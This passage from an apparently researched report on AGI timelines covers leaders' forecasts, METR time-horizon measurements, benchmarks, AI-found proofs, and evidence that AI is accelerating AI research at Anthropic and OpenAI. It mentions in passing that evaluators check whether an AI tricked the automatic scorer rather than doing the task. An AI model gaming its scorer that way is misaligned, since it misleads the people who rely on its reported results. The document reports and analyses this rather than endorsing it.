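| Hassabis | January 2026, Davos (Kahn) | AGI, with all human cognitive abilities | End of 2030 | 50 percent |
| Hassabis | January 2026, Davos (Kahn) | AGI | 2031–2036 | Range only |
| Hassabis | October 2026, *Wall Street Journal* (Kanchwala) | AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Range only |
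| Legg | 2011, LessWrong | Roughly human-level machine intelligence | 2028 | 50 percent |
| Legg | November 2026 (Digg) | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 | 65 percent, provisional |
| Pichai | June 2025, Lex Fridman's podcast | AGI | Slightly after 2030 | "Probably", in effect |
| Amodei | October 2024, essay | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest | "Could" |
| Amodei | January 2025, Davos (Kanchwala) | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | Early 2027 to early 2028 | None given |
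| Amodei | January 2026, essay | Powerful AI | Early 2027 to early 2028 | "Decent chance" |
| Musk | April 2024, Tangen interview | AI smarter than the smartest human | End of 2025 | Probable; within two years at most |
| Musk | June 2025, start-up event | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026 | "For sure" |
| Musk | January 2026, Davos | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026 | Possible; 2027 at the latest |
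| Altman | January 2025, Bloomberg | AGI | January 2029 | Probable |
| Altman | September 2025, *Die Welt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) | Models that do things people cannot | 2030 | "Very surprised" otherwise |
| Altman | December 2025, podcast (Windows Central) | AGI | Already past | Possible |
| Altman | July 2026, podcast (龙) | AGI | "Very close" | None given |
| Brockman | September 2026, briefing (Fried) | AGI | Now | Personal belief |
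| Huang | November 2023, DealBook | AI that does about as well as people on tests | Late 2028 | Conditional on that definition |
| Huang | September 2026, press reports | AGI | "Now" | None given |
| Zuckerberg | July 2025, essay | Superintelligence | No date | "In sight" |

### How far each date moved

A leader's date for AGI has moved earlier if their newer forecast gives an earlier date than their older one did. If both forecasts give the same date, it has not moved, even though AGI is now closer because time has passed.

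The midpoint of Hassabis's range for AGI moved four and a quarter years earlier between January and October 2026. At Davos in January, it was about the middle of 2033, seven and a half years away. In October, it was spring 2029, two and a half years away.

The size of that shift depends heavily on the starting point. Measured from his even odds by the end of 2030, it is less than two years. It is smaller still when measured from the *Wall Street Journal*'s earlier figure of three to five years. If he gave that figure in January, its midpoint was early 2030, and his date has moved earlier by only about nine months. His date moved earlier in all three comparisons, but the change looks dramatic only when measured from the Davos range.

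Musk has pushed back his date for AI smarter than any human. In April 2024 he expected it by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 he thought it might come by the end of 2026, a slip of 12 months in 21. Over the same period his outer limit slipped by 20 months, from April 2026 ("within two years") to December 2027 ("no later than next year"), so it was almost as far away as before.

| Speaker | Earlier date | Later date | Movement |
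|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Mid-2033, or the end of 2030 | Spring 2029 | Closer, by about two to four years |
| Legg | 2028 | Some time in 2027 | Slightly closer, after some fourteen years without change |
| Amodei | Early 2027 to early 2028 | Early 2027 to early 2028 | Fixed |
| Musk | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | Receded by a year |
| Altman | By January 2029 | "Very close" in July 2026 | Closer, by an amount nobody can calculate |
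| Huang | By late 2028 | September 2026 | Up to two years closer, or no change |
| Pichai, Zuckerberg | One date, or none | None | No comparison possible |

Amodei's dates are the most consistent, since two to three years in January 2025 and one to two years in January 2026 both mean January 2027 to January 2028. They look less consistent if one starts from Anthropic's March 2025 statement, which pointed to late 2026. That date has now come, and in January 2026 Amodei was already allowing for 2028. Legg's later date follows from his 65 percent estimate, which implies that the chance of AGI having arrived reaches 50 percent before the start of 2028. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each month until it does, that happens in about August 2027.

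Huang's "within five years" gave a latest date, not a best guess, so an arrival in 2026 would fit his forecast without any revision. His date and Altman's also depend on how they define AGI. Either man could make his date several years earlier by choosing an easier definition, without any new evidence about what the machines can do.

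## How fast are measured AI capabilities improving?

Measured AI capabilities are improving very fast, and on most measures they have improved faster since 2024 than before. The best-known measure is the length of software task an AI can complete, which has recently doubled about every four months. This pace lends some support to the leaders' short AGI timelines, but how much depends on whether success at tasks with clear answers carries over to other kinds of work, and there is much less evidence about that.

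### How METR measures a time horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They measure a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An AI's 50 percent horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to the person's time, and the AI usually works several times faster.

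METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and an automatic scorer. It then pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a one-hour attempt and a four-hour attempt average to two hours. In their reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four attempts per task. For 29 percent of tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

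Next, METR gives the AI the same tasks, along with tools for running code, and lets it try each one six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, human reviewers then check suspicious runs, in case the AI tricked the scorer instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log<sub>2</sub>(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *α* reflects the AI's ability, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, *p* / (1 − *p*), are even at the 50 percent horizon and four to one at the 80 percent horizon.

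In METR's original measurements, GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but its 80 percent horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. These figures imply that *β* is about 0.57, so halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by about 1.76. On that curve, GPT-5 has a 64 percent chance of completing a 68-minute task and still only a 76 percent chance of completing a 34-minute one. Its 99 percent horizon would be about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent figure because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one.

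Even among tasks as long as a model's 50 percent horizon, its chance of success varies widely from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The latest values

| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR, version 1.1 |
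| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | METR, version 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | METR, version 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | METR, version 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | None given | Faisal |

Most of these values come from version 1.1 of the method, which METR (2026) released in January. It uses 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. The new tasks raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55 percent and lowered the original GPT-4's by 35 percent, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 therefore fell from 165 days to 131, with a range of 107 to 161, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period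 from 2019, it stayed at 196 days.

Two months later, METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered the estimated 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. The January values in the table predate this correction.

By then the best models were becoming too capable for the tests to measure reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours but did not take the estimate literally, because the data were consistent with anything from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

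*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the update found a time horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the older doubling time of about seven months.

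The two most recent values in the table fit the faster rate. Twelve hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months, would become about 46 hours by early September. But this is weak confirmation, because the February figure was so uncertain and the two values come from different sets of tasks. Astra also may not be the best model at such work. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its November release and judged it "a substantial step above" Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check.

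### Many benchmarks in one index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100 percent, so no single test can compare GPT-4 with a model from 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI gets around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model together, from all the scores available:

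score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*s*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose *s* is 1 and an older model scores 90 percent on an easy test and 10 percent on a hard one. The hard test is then 4.4 units more difficult. If a newer model scores 73 percent on the hard test, its ability is 3.2 units above the older model's. The easy test would be a poor measure of this difference because the newer model would score over 99 percent on it. Linking a series of tests through models that took more than one of them can connect models that never took a useful test in common.

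Nguyen and Fithian point out, however, that Epoch's index is harder to interpret than METR's measure. A reader who has never seen METR's data can understand "twelve hours of work," but needs other models' scores to make sense of ten points on Epoch's scale.

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 a year before then. In a broader analysis, Epoch found a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on WeirdML, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, but it had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models and could easily have missed a change. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if much of the speed-up came from reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check.

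Some benchmarks went from almost impossible for AI models to nearly solved in about two years. When Epoch published FrontierMath, a set of original, very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024, leading models solved fewer than 2 percent of them. By September 2026 the best score was 94 percent, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026).

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of expert-level questions across many academic subjects. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best score in their paper was 8 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools. The early models were tested without tools, so part of the rise may come from the tools.

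### Problems nobody had solved

In 2026 AI also began to solve famous open problems, whose solutions it could not have memorised because none existed. The best known result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for which people supplied the initial strategies. How much people contributed to the other results varied considerably.

On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof by an AI about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists had calculated with the theory for decades without knowing whether it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof establishes that the "pure" theory, which leaves out matter, is well defined. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. But the committee (Douglas, Gross and colleagues) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*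 (2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. The result is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and in late November nobody had yet proved the other half, the "mass gap".

On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper with a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had asked about for decades. The problem concerns operators, which turn one vector into another. An operator given by a square table of complex numbers with at least two rows always maps some line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space likewise maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. The counterexample is an operator that does not. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (2026) reports that an internal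 model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks.

An internal Anthropic model disproved two assumptions on which researchers in theoretical computer science had built many other results. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list of *n* that add up to zero. The standard method takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, and researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers it to 1.9992. The paper also lowers the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. The model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. The result's importance is theoretical, because for a list of a million numbers the new exponent saves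 only about 1 percent of the steps, before any overheads.

In July, Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

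AI can prove theorems that generations of mathematicians could not, even though the best measured horizon is only about a week. This is possible because METR measures how often a single attempt succeeds, while a company working on an open problem can make thousands of attempts, discard the failures and publish the one that passes the check. A success rate of one in a thousand could then be enough to settle a famous problem, but an office worker with that record would be useless, because checking all the bad work would take too long. Companies also don't publish a list of the problems their models failed to solve, so the proofs show very high peak ability but not how often the models succeed.

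### How far the numbers can be trusted

Benchmark contamination is a serious worry because a model that saw the answers in training would score well without being able to solve new problems. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. METR keeps many of its tasks private, but *How to game the METR plot* argues that few of them fall in the range of task lengths that determines a leading model's time horizon, and that their descriptions are public. A company could therefore raise its result by training on similar tasks.

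The open problems are good evidence that contamination doesn't explain most of the progress. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a separate calculation, is also good evidence because it finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, with a range of 3.8 to 5.8, on tasks that METR did not write. Its results match METR's much better on the speed of progress than on the current level, since it gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours, about three times METR's estimate.

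If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

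An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious, because it would change the doubling time. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data. Version 1.1 had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and Faisal reports that the human times in the November update are mostly estimates, so the newest part of the trend is the least certain. Still, Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes completed 14 of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. That is strong evidence that its horizon was long, though nobody can say how long.

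Equal steps on METR's chart may also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models moved through this easier range mainly in 2024 and early 2025, which could explain some of the apparent speed-up, but not the growth since then.

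Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no scale measures how much better an AI has become. He is right that whether progress looks exponential depends partly on the scale. The same models' scores have risen exponentially on METR's chart but closer to linearly on Epoch's index. But his objection is weaker against a claim that AI can now do a particular job, because that claim doesn't depend on the scale.

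### From tests to ordinary work

It is unclear whether ability at well-specified tasks carries over to work where success is hard to define. METR's November update included a few tasks of this less defined kind. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models judged philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

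Models are improving even on this work. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. There are too few tasks to calculate a doubling time for judgement, and it could be much longer than the doubling time for code.

Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks. METR warns that its tasks resemble work given to a new employee or freelancer who knows nothing about the project, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. For example, code can pass every automatic test but still be too badly organised for a colleague to use.

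Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate AI time horizons on real work. Faisal reports that Naam estimated models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take employees about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the difference may arise because the longer horizons are estimated from models' scores on Epoch's index, not measured by METR, and because employees know their own projects and so finish the same task faster than METR's contractors would.

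A constant gap would delay useful AI by only about a year and a half, since a 33-fold difference is about five doublings at the current rate. A growing gap would matter much more, and Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. Four months is too short to show whether this will continue. If real-work horizons also begin to double every few months, METR's trend will be a good guide to ordinary jobs after a delay; otherwise, it will mostly be a guide to work that can be checked automatically.

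### Which definitions of AGI these results bear on

The measurements are most relevant to Amodei's "powerful AI". A horizon of about a week comes close to the long periods of independent work he requires, but only at a 50 percent success rate. The 2026 proofs are strong evidence on his Nobel Prize standard for mathematics and theoretical computer science, but not for biology or other subjects that require experiments. Scores on fixed tests are also directly relevant to the weak AGI question on Metaculus.

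These measurements are weaker evidence of progress toward AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, which covers most economically valuable work. Most of that work is not software, and much of it can't be scored automatically. Whether a model meets Legg's definition of minimal AGI depends on its worst failures at ordinary cognitive tasks, which a high average score can hide. Like the Riemann proof, the other proofs fall short of Hassabis's standard because people had posed the questions. METR's test-design task is closer to what he has in mind, and the best models have barely reached the bar on it.

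HLMI and full automation of labour depend on physical work and cost, which the measurements leave out. The measurements could all keep rising at the present rate without showing that a machine can repair a roof, or do it for less than a roofer charges.

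## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI is very probably speeding up AI development at the leading companies already. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. The shortest AGI timelines also depend on each gain in the models making the next one come sooner, and the evidence for this is much thinner.

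### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data while preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR team was at the company from 12 August to 29 October, working roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

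METR's team saw benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, figures on training computation, headcount and AI use, staff surveys, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR was largely analysing measurements that Anthropic had made.

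METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares the pace of AI progress since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Its main public measure is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the last year brought roughly two years of progress at the old rate. Overall, METR is less certain than that interval suggests, and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

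Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Or its competitors may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores misleading.

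Much also depends on models the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise no change of pace. Recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's earlier published assessments.

Anthropic's figures were close to METR's. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The agreement adds little confidence, since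 both organisations used Anthropic's data. It is more telling that, by Mowshowitz's account, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company can speed up without help from AI, for example by buying more chips or hiring better people. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause this acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%".

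That 80 percent applies only to the extra progress. At 1.9 times the old pace, the extra is 0.9, and 80 percent of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Multiplying the causes' effects instead of adding them gives almost the same answer, because 1.9<sup>0.8</sup> is also about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrived at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and moved their forecasts much earlier as a result.

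If AI's share is 80 percent throughout, METR's other estimates imply the following.

| Estimate | Overall pace, compared with before | Pace from AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Main analysis, low end of the 95 percent interval | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Main analysis, high end of the 95 percent interval | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 2.5 |
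| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The 80 percent figure is the weakest number here because outsiders can't see the reasons for it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also warns that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so even someone who had read it all might not be sure.

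METR disclosed two other facts that affect how far to trust the assessment. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had also been discussing a job with Anthropic, and received an offer but declined it; a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and it was free to tell readers when a finding depended on something Anthropic had removed. Its judgement deserves considerable weight, but outsiders cannot check it.

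Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and if the cause is plausibly AI doing the research. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, but METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

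METR did not find that AI was improving itself without people. Models could not yet make highly significant contributions, fully on their own, to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", early hints that such contributions might come soon. All the publicly available numbers concern well-specified tasks, so they do not resolve Hassabis's doubt about whether AI can improve itself without people in messier subjects.

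### OpenAI's intern and its automated researcher

OpenAI has published less about its overall pace of progress but more about its agents' daily work. In autumn 2025 it set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. That September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal by its own measurements and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

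A November follow-up with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often the agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimates. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

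An intern who finishes about a third of day-long assignments alone is useful but needs supervision, which OpenAI's definition of an intern allows. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

The success rates may also understate or overstate how much agents have improved, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks, which would hold the success rate down. Researchers may also learn which tasks agents are good at and hand over more of those, which would push it up.

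Agents' success varied widely with the kind of work. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

OpenAI's researchers nevertheless use agents heavily. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. Udinmwen reports that by November some were using up to $23,000 a day. For every eight-hour day a person worked in the research organisation, agents worked the equivalent of 3.1. But agents may have spent some of that time on failed attempts or on things a person would never have bothered to do, so OpenAI wasn't necessarily getting four times as much research done.

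Evidence on output is harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but its computing power had grown too, and more chips would allow more experiments with or without agents. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the company's main technical support channels, and falling attendance led one team to end its sessions for helping colleagues fix experiments. Agents seem to have taken over this troubleshooting, which used to delay research. But they do very little high-level planning, and people still set priorities and choose which ideas to pursue.

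### Engineers on the Codex project

Most of the evidence from inside the companies is private, but anyone can read the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Epoch AI used this code to estimate how much work engineers got done in a day. It examined 7,524 changes accepted into the project between April 2025 and June 2026, and asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to make each one without AI. It then added up the estimated hours for each person on each day.

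Among 41 core contributors, 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026 produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours unaided. The share was 2 percent a year earlier, but that represents only about two of 101 working days. The quarters in between are more informative. The share rose from about 1 percent in the second half of 2025 to 5 percent in early 2026, which fits METR's finding that something changed around the end of 2025.

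Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time AI saved. An engineer might ask an agent for an elaborate testing tool that would have taken three days to write by hand. Without AI, the engineer would have written a crude version in an hour or done without. The estimate would be three days, though the engineer saved an hour at most. The AI judges' estimates of absolute times were also imprecise. On a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. The study has no comparison group of engineers working without AI, so it can't show that AI caused the rise.

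There is a similar gap between code and research at Anthropic, which reported that its contributors added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies researchers were getting more than twice as much done, if the code was as good and concise as before. He presents this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

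### One slow step

Amodei acknowledges that AI can't hurry some steps in developing a model, and even a small share of such work sharply limits the total gain. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days. The whole is about 3.6 times faster, not ten. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, then

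overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Even if AI did the 80 days' work instantly, the project would still take 20 days, making it only five times faster overall. The slow part, which was a fifth of the original project, takes up 71 percent of the shortened 28-day version. At that point, doubling the speed of the slow part would save more time than making the rest a hundred times faster. OpenAI expects something like this, writing that the least automatable tasks will take a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

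The formula holds only if the steps come one after another and researchers can't do less of the slow one. In practice, they have some choice. If a large experiment takes weeks, they might use cheap AI labour to plan it better, or replace it with several small ones. How far they can do this is central to the dispute about superintelligence.

### Cotra's argument

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's doubling is more dramatic than it looks, because if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

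She begins with effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. AI has not made Anthropic's training computation grow faster, so the whole acceleration must come from better algorithms. To double the growth rate of effective compute, algorithms must now improve three times as fast if they used to provide half the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to provide two-thirds. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

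Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *E*, matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(*L* × *E*)

If *E* follows its previous trend, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Linch (2026) similarly argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that physicists at Los Alamos who thought twice as fast would not have built the first atomic bomb in half the time.

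Cotra then raises the figure to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. By a factor of ten, she means that it is as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes, rather than nine extra colleagues, who would get in one another's way.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The compounding would come from the same feedback loop that Amodei's forecast depends on.

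A simplified example shows how a year could be enough. Suppose progress now runs at twice the old pace, and the pace doubles each time the models gain what used to be a year's worth of improvement. The next year's worth takes six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, then three weeks. No matter how many steps follow, the total stays under a year. If the pace doubles only after every two years' worth of improvement, the total stays under two years. And if ideas become harder to find as fast as AI adds to research effort, each year's worth keeps taking six months. METR's finding of a doubled pace over one year is compatible with all three cases.

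### Why compounding might stall

Computing power is the most important constraint. In Cotra's formula, enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips, but in the slow-step formula it can't, and progress soon reaches a ceiling. Nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth at ten or a hundred times today's research labour, because no company has had that much. OpenAI says computing power already limits progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

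Sceptics who rely on this constraint still have to explain METR's result. If labour has a weight of one-third and computing power two-thirds, which gives labour less weight than Cotra assumes, then labour must have grown 8- to 27-fold for algorithms to advance two to three times as fast. So a severe shortage of computing power implies either that AI is already helping researchers enormously or that METR has credited AI with too much of the acceleration. The second seems at least as likely, given how uncertain METR is about the 80 percent.

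Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is serious evidence for Cotra's view, but Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

Experiments also take time, however clever the researcher. In the simplified example, the fourth step fits a year of progress at the old pace into about three weeks. A training run longer than that would not finish in time to influence the next model. AI would have to learn what it needed from much smaller experiments, or predict the results of large ones without running them. It might manage this for a while, but a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

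Cotra already allows for ideas becoming harder to find, which raises her estimate of how much AI must be helping today. Because ideas are becoming harder to find and Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before, AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at the new pace, and it would have to grow even faster to cause runaway acceleration.

The factor of 12 reported by Anthropic's staff is weak support for Cotra's figure of ten. The reports are informal, and people are bad at judging how much time a tool saves them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it gave little evidence about risk, because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". Self-reports matter less for METR's main estimate of the pace, which comes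 from benchmark scores. They could still affect its estimate of how much AI contributes to that pace, since METR saw the interviews and surveys.

Given these objections, METR's figures alone probably do not imply a runaway within a year, but the objections do not rule one out. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a November conversation, Ege Erdil gave around a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

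## What do surveys of researchers and panels of forecasters expect?

Researchers and forecasters outside the leading companies mostly expect AGI much later than the companies' leaders do. In the largest survey of AI researchers, from October 2023, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047. In spring 2026, an expert panel's median forecast for a less demanding kind of AGI was 2050. Metaculus users are the exception, with forecasts around 2030. But the wording of a question can change the answer by decades, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

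### Surveys of published researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who publish at the top AI venues. In the 2023 round, 2,778 people responded (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

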